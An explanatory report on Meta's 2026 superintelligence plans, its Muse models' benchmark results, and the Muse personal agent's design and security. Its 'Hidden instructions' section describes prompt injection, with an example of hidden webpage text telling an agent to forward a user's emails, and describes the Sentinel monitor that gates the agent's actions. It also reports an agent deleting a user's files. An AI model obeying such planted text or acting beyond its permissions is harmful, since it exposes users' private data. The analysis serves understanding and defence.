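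His own numbers count against that solution. He suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. If such a system had 10% of the world's computing power, and everyone else's agents shared the other 90% without the improvement, it would have about 11 times as much intelligence as all of them combined (1,000 units against 90). It would match them with only about 1%. A majority share for the public would preserve the balance only if the improvements reached the public's agents almost immediately, and the people running the leading system would have to choose to share them. Zuckerberg also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but he admits there may be no way to count on the resulting systems being benevolent.

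### What about people who want to do harm?

Giving everyone a superintelligence would also give one to criminals. Zuckerberg replies that the police and the armed forces will have more computing power than any criminal, and sometimes better models. On hacking, he argues that widely available AI will help defenders find and fix weaknesses, as many programmers already do with open-source software. He proposes that labs give governments early versions of new models still in training, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public gets access.

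This argument is reasonable for software, which a company can repair on millions of machines overnight, but weaker for biology, because nobody can distribute immunity to a new virus that quickly. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments, and says labs should keep reducing the risk in their models and change their approach if "harmful examples emerge". That would be sensible for harms that begin small. Platformer objects that he never explains how he would deal with "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic, which could be disastrous the first time it happened.

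Even so, there is a good case for distributing AI widely. Central control also requires trusting a few executives or officials whose decisions outsiders can hardly inspect, and Zuckerberg is right that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has a poor historical record. If labs kept their best models to themselves, nobody else could check what those models were doing or use comparable ones to resist them. Platformer's writer, who thinks little of the essay, agrees that concentrated AI power "really is terrifying". Wide access also lets many people find faults while the models are weak enough that mistakes are survivable. It protects people from whoever would otherwise monopolise AI, but they would still need some other protection from an AI that its owner can't control.

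### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Wang wrote about that second danger in a post on X on 22 November 2026, which went much further than his Delhi speech. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude. Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would matter greatly. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said models would be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He had not mentioned the bomb when he described Los Alamos in Delhi.

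Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He called it lazy thinking in the industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted technology that gave everyone "greater agency and empowerment", and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

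The goal is the one Zuckerberg set out in 2025, in similar language. The warning is harder to reconcile with Meta's plan. If nobody can control a system 1,000 times as capable as a human, giving one to every person would produce billions of uncontrollable systems. Wang could answer that he was talking about unconstrained self-improvement and an extreme gap in ability, and that a moderately superhuman assistant with firm limits is different. That position is consistent and suits the modest examples he gave in Delhi. It also implies that personal superintelligence must stop short of what the industry may soon be able to build, and neither the speech nor the August essay includes a stopping point.

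Wang's criticism of people who treat superintelligence as inevitable also applies to his employer. Zuckerberg opens the August essay by stating that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and he warns that any policy delaying American model releases, "even by a month", could put the country's lead at risk. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, notes that Zuckerberg also rejected a September call for a global slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which Altman supported. Other people at Meta disagree with Zuckerberg. According to Platformer, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed a July statement calling on the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

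The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang told Favreau he had meant that "this path is not inevitable". He defended Meta by citing its safety work, its months-long delay of a Muse launch, and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on self-improvement.

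The argument soon moved from Meta to Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that executives elsewhere were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed Wang and Altman among those warning against a loss of human control. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to give up free will "absurd", and wrote that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines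 do more of their work and make more of their decisions. A personal agent that runs its owner's health, money and friendships would make the two questions even harder to separate.

Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. He believes most of their leaders know people don't want one, but talk vaguely about democracy and hope a solution will appear. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't just as bad or worse is not to build superintelligent AI. He challenges others to propose a better plan and says he would welcome one. Wang's reply to Favreau doesn't provide one, because Meta could delay a launch and give customers most of its computing power without limiting how capable its models become.

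## Did the promised models arrive, and how good are they?

Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, on 8 April 2026. Wang had promised new models "in the next couple of months" 48 days earlier, so he met his deadline. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that his team had worked on the model, code-named Avocado, for nine months, so they had done most of the work before he spoke in Delhi and the promise carried little risk.

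Meta then released improved versions of Muse Spark on 9 July (1.1), 5 August (1.2) and 2 September (1.3). On 10 August it added Muse Glimmer, a small model that anyone can download. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, which is built on a larger base than Muse Spark, and a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full.

### Into WhatsApp and the glasses

Wang had also said the models would be "deeply integrated with our products". At first Muse Spark ran only in the Meta AI app and on its website, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). On 12 May Meta announced that it was bringing the model "everywhere", but the model was only starting to appear in Meta AI inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads. Owners of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada would get it gradually over the next few weeks, and owners of the Meta Ray-Ban Display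 would get it in the summer.

"Deeply" seems a fair description of how Meta integrated Muse Spark. Meta was testing a feature that lets someone in a group chat open a side chat and get a private answer based on the group's discussion. A shopping mode searches nearby second-hand listings on Facebook Marketplace alongside shops elsewhere on the internet, and shows each item on a map. A company without a social network couldn't easily copy these features.

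Meta released the later models to developers first. It launched the Meta Model API with Muse Spark 1.1, which let developers build Meta's models into their own software. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as the first time Meta had charged for access to its models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that version for the API and for Muse Code, Meta's programming tool.

Muse Wonder also started in those two places. Meta promised in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that the model would "soon" run in its consumer product, the Muse agent, beginning with paying subscribers. Everyone else would later get specialised models that Meta develops with Muse Wonder's help. So when Meta announced its best test results in October, a WhatsApp user in Delhi could not yet use the model that achieved them.

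### How Meta built Muse Spark

Meta's longer technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes three ways Meta uses more computing power to make a better model: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and giving the model longer to think before it answers.

Meta had rebuilt its software, model design and data selection for pre-training, the text-prediction stage. It claims that the new method reaches the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. To work this out, its researchers trained a series of small models and fitted the results to a scaling law, a curve that predicts how performance improves as computing power increases. They then compared how much computing power each method needs to reach the same level.

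A common form of scaling law is E = a × C^(−b), where E is the model's prediction error, C is the computing power, and a and b are numbers that researchers estimate from the small models. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. On that assumption, a method that is ten times as efficient reduces the error by about 11% for the same computing power. A small reduction in this kind of error can make a large difference to what a model can do. AI companies care so much about efficiency because the other way to get that 11% is to use ten times as much computing power.

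Meta compared Muse Spark with Maverick, its own disappointing model from the year before. The post also says that Muse Spark is much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", but this presumably excludes the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't publish the figures needed for such a comparison. Meta's claim is also about the efficiency of its method, and doesn't mean that Muse Spark cost a tenth as much to train as Maverick.

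Meta tracked its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful attempts, with two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. If a model's pass@1 on a problem is 30% and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.7^16, or about 0.3%, so its pass@16 is about 99.7%.

A model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven also has an average pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@16 is no higher, because extra attempts don't help. Reinforcement learning can push a model in this direction by teaching it to repeat the approaches that worked and drop the rest. Meta reports that both measures rose steadily during training, which suggests that Muse Spark became more reliable without losing its variety of approaches. Accuracy also rose on tasks that Meta had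 kept out of the training.

Pass@1 is usually the relevant measure for a personal agent, because someone who asks an agent to book a venue wants one correct booking, not 16 attempts. A high pass@16 is more useful when a computer can check every attempt and keep the right one, as in many programming tasks.

The third method is to let the model reason at length before it answers. This costs money every time anyone asks a question, and Meta wanted to serve billions of people. Meta therefore rewarded the model for correct answers but subtracted a penalty for long thinking. On some tests, including AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. After that, its answers grew longer again and its results improved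 further.

Meta also built a "Contemplating mode", in which several agents work on a hard question at once. Four agents that each think for five minutes finish in about five minutes, while one agent would need 20 minutes to do the same amount of thinking. The computing cost is roughly the same, but the user waits less. The system then has to pick or combine the agents' answers, so one agent's correct answer helps only if the system recognises it.

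### What the first tests showed

In Contemplating mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields, and 38% on FrontierScience Research, a set of scientific research problems. Meta ran these tests itself and cited the results as evidence that the model could compete with the most intensive reasoning modes of Google's and OpenAI's models. Meta also admitted to "performance gaps" in programming and in long tasks for agents.

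After the trouble over Llama 4, few people were going to trust Meta's own figures. Meta gave early access to Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the model scored 52 on the index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release. Wang's modest forecast that the first models "will be good" was accurate.

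Muse Spark did best at interpreting images, where it ranked second among the models tested. It scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, the third-best result. Meta reported 58%, but that figure came from several agents working together, and the tests may have differed in other ways. The thinking penalty seems to have worked. Muse Spark produced 58 million tokens across all the tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

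Muse Spark was weaker at the work an agent does, which personal superintelligence most depends on. Artificial Analysis has models carry out realistic office tasks and rates them on a scale like the one used for chess players. Muse Spark scored 1427, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, scored 1648. Under the standard chess formula, that 221-point gap means Claude's work would win about 78% of direct comparisons.

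Meta improved this part quickly. On a revised version of the same test, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1371 in July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put version 1.2 at 1631 the next month, in fifth place. Claude Opus 5 was by then in first place, 221 points higher at 1852. Version 1.2 also gave fewer false answers on a test of factual knowledge because it declined to answer more often, but its share of correct answers fell from 41% to 38%. This is probably a good tradeoff for an assistant that gives advice about health or money.

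On the overall index, Meta seemed to fall back in the summer and then catch up. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave that model 51 when Claude Fable 5 led with 60. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 reached 62, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). But that score belonged to a version that thinks for longer, which Meta at first offered only to selected partners while it finished safety tests. Llama 4's best score also belonged to a version the public couldn't use, but this time the restriction was publicly known and the version later became available.

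### What Muse Wonder can do

Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and designed it around two abilities a personal agent needs. "Active Memory" means remembering facts about the user between conversations and bringing them up when relevant. "Active Focus" means persisting with a difficult task by trying other approaches when one fails, and checking with the user before important steps. An agent would need both to help someone keep to a health plan, which was Wang's example.

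Meta tested memory with its own benchmark, MemoryBench, on which Muse Wonder scored 85.6. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) compares this with 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The MemoryBench section of Meta's report doesn't give the number of questions. The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, tried to check the result but could not get access to Muse Wonder with its privacy settings. It gave a 24-question memory test to four other models, but all four answered every question correctly, so the test was too easy to rank them.

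The programming results are easier to check. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), an article on the Korean PyTorch developers' forum, goes through Meta's 14-row table comparing its two new models with three rivals. A Muse Wonder model came first in seven rows and Claude Opus 5.5 in six. Meta's largest leads included two tests of long programming jobs, DeepSWE (79.0) and SWE-Marathon (57.5). On SWE-Marathon's public leaderboard, Muse Wonder Full has a lower score of 53.1%, which still puts it first, but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

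Muse Wonder Full took most of those first places, and people can use it only with a Muse Code subscription costing at least $50 a month. The standard Muse Wonder, which developers can build into their own products, beat all three rivals in only four of the 14 rows.

Meta also tried to answer the suspicion that AI companies train their models for the popular tests, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Its researchers ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and compared each model's scores on tasks they had targeted in the later stages of training with its scores on tasks they had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict for a model with the same score on the targeted ones. This suggests that the newer model's gains did not come merely from drilling on particular kinds of task. Meta's explanation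 is that Muse Wonder learned more in pre-training, so what it learns later carries over better to other tasks.

The experiment is sensible because nobody can anticipate everything people will ask a personal agent to do. But Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared Muse Wonder Full only with its own older model. The result shows that Meta's models are getting better at unfamiliar work, but not how they compare with other companies' models.

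### Has Meta pushed the frontier?

Meta claimed in its October announcement that in 14 months it had gone from rebuilding its systems to "pushing the frontier", the phrase Wang used in Delhi. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier. It also quotes Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, who said that Meta "caught up way faster than I thought".

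Independent results that week supported them. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Vals, another testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first for cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests.

Two weeks later Meta's position looked much worse. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a harder version, in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full was among the models tested, so it can't have scored more than 50. Some of this is just what happens when tests get harder, and Muse Spark 1.3 has had three quite different scores since September. But the change did not affect every company equally:

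| Model | Index in early September | Version 4.3 | Version 5, from late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (longest thinking) | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| Muse Wonder Full | not yet released | 56 | 50 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not yet released | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | not yet released | 65 |

The middle score for Muse Spark 1.3 comes from an Artificial Analysis post that The Code reproduces, and the latest one comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Between versions 4.3 and 5, Muse Wonder Full lost at least six points, Claude Opus 5.5's score did not change, and GPT-6 Astra gained four. Meta's model went from three points ahead of OpenAI's to at least seven behind, though neither company had changed anything.

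There are at least two possible reasons. Questions or answers that developers can't see now account for 60% of the index, so a company that had trained its models for the public tests would lose its advantage. The new version also heavily weights two new tests, one of scientific research tasks and one of changes to real software projects, and Muse Wonder may be worse at those. We can't tell which it is from the published scores. Either way, the harder index is the closest thing to an outside check on Meta's claim about unfamiliar tasks, and Muse Wonder's result on it is unflattering.

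Meta's rivals also kept releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second. The best Muse model was then at least 15 points behind the leader. On 23 November, Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026) contrasted Wang's latest post on X with the Muse models' ranking. The index supports the headline. The proof that had prompted Wang's post came from Anthropic's Claude.

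Meta pushed the frontier in a few areas in October. Besides its cybersecurity and SWE-Marathon results, Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model on the October index's GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, where it completed 33% of the tasks without failing any part. A personal AI should do this kind of work well, such as reading a lease or an insurance policy correctly. On the overall index, Meta was ahead of OpenAI and Google in mid-October, but not Anthropic. It lost its lead over OpenAI when the harder version of the index came out, and by late November it was further behind the top model than in mid-October.

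The ranking also doesn't account for price, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to give its AI away. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task on the index, while Muse Spark 1.3 costs $2.39 and takes 15 minutes in its slowest mode. That difference matters for everyday tasks such as planning a guest list. But Muse Spark has lost some of its original efficiency. In its slowest mode, version 1.3 used 123 million tokens on the index, almost twice the median for models in its price range, so Meta seems to have achieved some of the improvement by having the model think longer.

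### From open to closed weights

Muse Spark was Meta's first leading model without open weights. Meta wrote in April that it hoped "to open-source future versions of the model", and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta started selling access to its closed models in July. It can charge for them because people can reach them only through its own service. If the weights were public, anyone with enough computers could offer the same models for less. Meta needs the income, given what it spends on data centres.

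Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer on 10 August, the day Zuckerberg published his long essay on giving everyone superintelligence. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a single data-centre chip or, in compressed form, on a powerful laptop. Its Apache 2.0 licence puts almost no restrictions on what people do with it. Meta had released the Llama models under its own, stricter licence, so Muse Glimmer is more open in this respect than any earlier model in Meta's main line.

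Muse Glimmer is also much weaker than the models Meta kept for itself. It scored 35 on the August index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2. Its score was good for its size, five points above a Google model with about as many parameters and 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick. But it rated below the human baseline on office tasks, and when it didn't answer correctly on the test of factual knowledge, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* lists its score as 6 on the harder index the firm now uses.

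Zuckerberg has therefore kept his promise of new open models in the Muse family. Meta also hoped to release open versions of Muse Spark, but it has not done so. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are all closed, as is Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis already lists Muse Spark 1.3 as superseded and recommends Muse Wonder instead, so Meta could now open the older model without losing many sales. Developers in India and elsewhere who want to run a Muse model on their own machines can only use Muse Glimmer.

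## How does Meta's personal agent work?

Meta launched the Muse agent, the closest thing yet to the assistant Wang described in Delhi, on 8 September 2026. It runs on the Muse models, and users send it instructions by text message in its own app or in WhatsApp. At first only adults in the United States could use it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives a yearlong exercise plan as an example of its tasks, which is close to Wang's health plan. The agent has a free version, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Wang described it as an early but big step towards personal superintelligence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

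### A computer in Meta's cloud

Each user gets a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, with its own storage and web browser, so the agent can keep working after the user closes the app. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a computer that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. Users choose which services to connect. Meta has built connections to Instagram, Facebook and some outside services, and the agent can write its own connections to others.

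In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) writes that he and his colleagues began using the agent in early 2026 and that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". They assumed that it would make mistakes and that attackers would try to hijack it, so they divided each machine in two. The agent reads web pages and runs programs in an inner compartment. Even full control of that compartment gives it no control over the rest of the machine, which holds the safety software and passwords. The agent can use a password to log in to a site without seeing the password.

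The Muse model doesn't run on the user's machine, so the machine has to send out some of the user's data whenever the agent needs to decide what to do. Meta may use these queries by default, but users can turn that off. David Singleton, who runs engineering for Meta's consumer AI products, has acknowledged that only company policy stops Meta from looking at what is on a user's machine. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems also depends only on company policy.

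Meta plans to fix this with a confidential version, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. In September it promised to release this version later in the year, and in late October Zuckerberg was still describing it as a future product.

### Memory and unprompted suggestions

The agent keeps what it learns from conversations and can act on a detail that someone mentioned only once. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of planning a dinner party. The agent turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggests a menu, and recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

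The agent also makes unprompted suggestions, which is the main difference between it and an ordinary chatbot. This is what Wang meant by an AI that points out things an organiser has not considered. To do this, the agent has to keep looking through the user's information between requests.

Users can tell the agent to "forget" specific things. That is easy enough with a single fact, such as a friend's nut allergy. But suppose a user mentions a diagnosis, the agent adapts their meal plan and exercise routine to it, and the user later asks it to forget the diagnosis. Another person could still guess the diagnosis from the meal plan. Meta's announcement does not explain whether "forget" covers conclusions the agent has already drawn, and forgetting can't undo emails the agent has already sent.

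### The Sentinel

A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs on the same machine as the Muse agent but separately from it. Nothing the Muse agent does can reach the internet unless the Sentinel lets it through. The Sentinel compares each action with the permissions the user has given, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Its questions reach the user without passing through the Muse model, so a hijacked agent can't reword them.

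A user can give the agent narrow permissions, such as reading email but not sending it, and can limit a permission to one task or a limited time. The agent is supposed to ask before it sends an email or buys anything, and it keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do. For payments, Stripe's Link service generates a card number that works only once, so the shop never gets the user's real card number.

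Meta's agent asks for approval before taking sensitive actions, but not before low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta executives told Axios that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Asking too rarely is also dangerous. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how a different agent, OpenClaw, had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

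### Planning a party

Wang's example of organising an event shows how these parts work together. Suppose a woman asks the agent to arrange a surprise party with 40 guests for her mother's sixtieth birthday.

The agent first needs a date, a budget and a guest list. It can find some of this in her calendar and old emails, but it also needs to know things she may never have written down, such as which uncles aren't speaking to each other. Even at this stage it could spoil the party, for example by putting it in a calendar that her mother shares.

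Next it looks for venues. It can probably read their websites without asking her, since Meta treats reading as low-risk, but these are also the first pages it reads that strangers have written. It then has to contact the venues, and some businesses don't want to deal with agents. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Other businesses only take bookings by phone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, found that contractors had quietly placed some of the agent's calls, and that Meta's own staff had raised privacy concerns. A user may therefore not realize that people, as well as software, are handling her family's plans.

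The agent must ask before it pays the deposit. The single-use card protects the user if the venue leaks the card number, but not if the agent books the wrong date. Link's protections cover problems such as lost items, price drops and returns, so they are more useful for buying a dress than for hiring a venue.

The invitations also need her approval. She could approve 40 emails one at a time, or let the agent write to the guests about the party until the day it takes place. Most people would choose the second option, which would also let the agent read and answer replies from 40 people without asking her.

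Small errors add up over a job like planning a party. If the job takes 60 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.99^60, or about 55%. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, and the agent could correct some of them itself, but a mistake about a guest's nut allergy could be dangerous.

### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI will read. For example, a venue's website could include white text on a white background instructing any AI that reads the page to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. The woman planning the party would not see the text, but the agent would read it and might follow the instruction.

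The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the web page and the attacker's line as one stream of text, and has to work out from the content which of them to follow. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to do this for language models. Developers can train a model to resist the attack, as Meta did, but this makes it less likely to work without ruling it out. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the first Muse Spark, like many similar models, was susceptible to prompt injection when it acted as an agent.

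Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. An agent planning a party needs all three abilities. It needs the guests' addresses to invite them, has to read about venues to choose one, and has to contact someone to book anything.

The Sentinel is therefore probably the most important part of the design, because it limits the damage an attacker can do after tricking the model. If a hijacked agent tried to send the woman's emails to a stranger, the Sentinel should block it or ask her first. But an attack that stayed within the permissions she had already given would be harder to stop. For example, a hijacked agent that is allowed to write to all 40 guests about the party could send them a link to a fake gift collection.

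Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so it clearly considers such attacks possible and serious. An attack can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. If a criminal sent a malicious email to each of 10 million users and one in 1,000 succeeded, 10,000 people would be affected.

### The flaws that researchers found

Researchers found serious flaws within weeks of the launch. The first to become public let malware already running on a Mac change a hidden setting in the Muse app and steal the token used to control the agent, without a prompt injection. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, demonstrated the flaw by using the token to get the location of an iPhone linked to the agent. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed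 the app within a day, but that companies have no central way to see what their employees' agents can access.

Wardle's attack required malware on the victim's computer, which would already have put the victim at risk. The next flaw was more worrying because it could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher reported it to Meta for a reward. Meta then decided to add a clearer safety warning to the product, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In November, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

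New software often has flaws, and paying outsiders to find them is good practice. A flaw in this agent could expose more sensitive information than a flaw in a recipe app, because the agent may have access to someone's email, health data and bank account.

### Why is it hard to know what someone wants?

A secure agent could still work towards the wrong goal. Wang promised an AI that knows "your goals", but the agent's data is mostly about behaviour. Someone who orders a takeaway every Friday may love it, or they may be too tired to cook and wish they weren't. An agent that orders the takeaway without being asked is helpful if they love it, but reinforces a bad habit if they are just tired.

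Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an observer can't infer what someone wants from behaviour alone without also assuming something about how they make mistakes. Many different combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them predict exactly the same behaviour. In an extreme case, someone who is good at getting what they want behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one either.

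People manage to tell whether a Friday takeaway is a treat or a lapse because they share assumptions about human weakness, and a language model learns many of the same assumptions from human writing. The agent could also ask the user, but asking too often would take up some of the time it was supposed to save.

Goals also conflict. The woman planning the party wants it to be generous but also wants to save for a house, and the agent can't learn from her emails how much of one she would give up for the other. Goals change too, so a training plan she set up in January may be wrong by March if she is injured or has lost interest. The agent shouldn't keep pushing a plan that no longer suits her, but if it drops the plan after two missed runs, it isn't much use to someone who wants help sticking to it.

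A model may not act on a goal even when the user has stated it clearly. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), Siyan Zhao and colleagues told models a preference and later asked a question to which it applied, using 3,000 such pairs. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless the researchers reminded them of it, even though it was still in their input. *LongMemEval* (2024), by Di Wu and colleagues, used 500 questions to test memory across many conversations and found that the accuracy of commercial assistants and other models fell by 30%.

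Those models are now out of date. Meta designed Muse Wonder's "Active Memory" to deal with this problem, but the model still made mistakes on Meta's own memory benchmark. Storing a fact is a separate ability from using it at the right moment, which matters when the fact is an allergy.

### Other people's information

An agent can't build a detailed picture of one person without collecting information about others. Planning the party requires the guests' addresses and diets, and perhaps why the uncles fell out. The guests haven't agreed to this. They can't see the agent's log or tell it to forget them, and many won't know it exists. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that the agent's memory could draw on the 3.9 billion people who use Meta's apps. That is an upper limit, since the agent had fewer than 10 million users at the time, but each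 user may have hundreds of contacts.

Meta says it trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission. Among friends, it is often unclear whose permission is needed. If a guest emails the woman to say she is pregnant and won't be drinking, the agent needs to order the guest a non-alcoholic drink without telling the caterer or the other guests why.

### What glasses would add

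Meta wants the agent to see and hear as well as read. In September it announced that the agent was "coming soon" to its AI glasses. Michael Abrash, a Meta scientist, explained why in Meta's *Contextual AI & the Future of Human Connection*. He carries his phone all day, he said, but it has "no understanding of my context, my goals, or my decision process". He suggested that a device with that understanding could improve his memory and decide which calls and messages to put through. One of his examples was conversation focus, a feature that helps wearers hear the person they are talking to but that they have to turn on by hand for now.

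If the woman wore smart glasses while looking round a venue for the party, the agent could detect steps at the entrance and remind her that her grandmother uses a wheelchair. It could also pick up a remark to a friend that she was worried about the cost, which she might never have typed.

But the agent would hear the friend too. Filming with glasses is also less obvious than holding up a phone. Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when they record, but bystanders can't tell from it what the agent will infer from the recording or how long it will remember. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a face search engine and other public databases, and found the names and home addresses of strangers they passed. Meta did not offer this system, but it shows how little has to be added to the glasses before they can identify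 people.

Several American states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. An agent that listens all day would have to get that agreement or process speech without keeping it.

### Ten million users

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the agent was downloaded 2.5 million times in its first 13 days. On 21 October Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people had used it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) describes these as people in the United States and Canada who had set up accounts, so some of them may have tried it only once.

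Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who had created an agent were using it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after the launch more than 3 million people were giving the agent at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. These numbers are impressive for a new product, though tiny compared with the billions of people who use Meta's apps every day.

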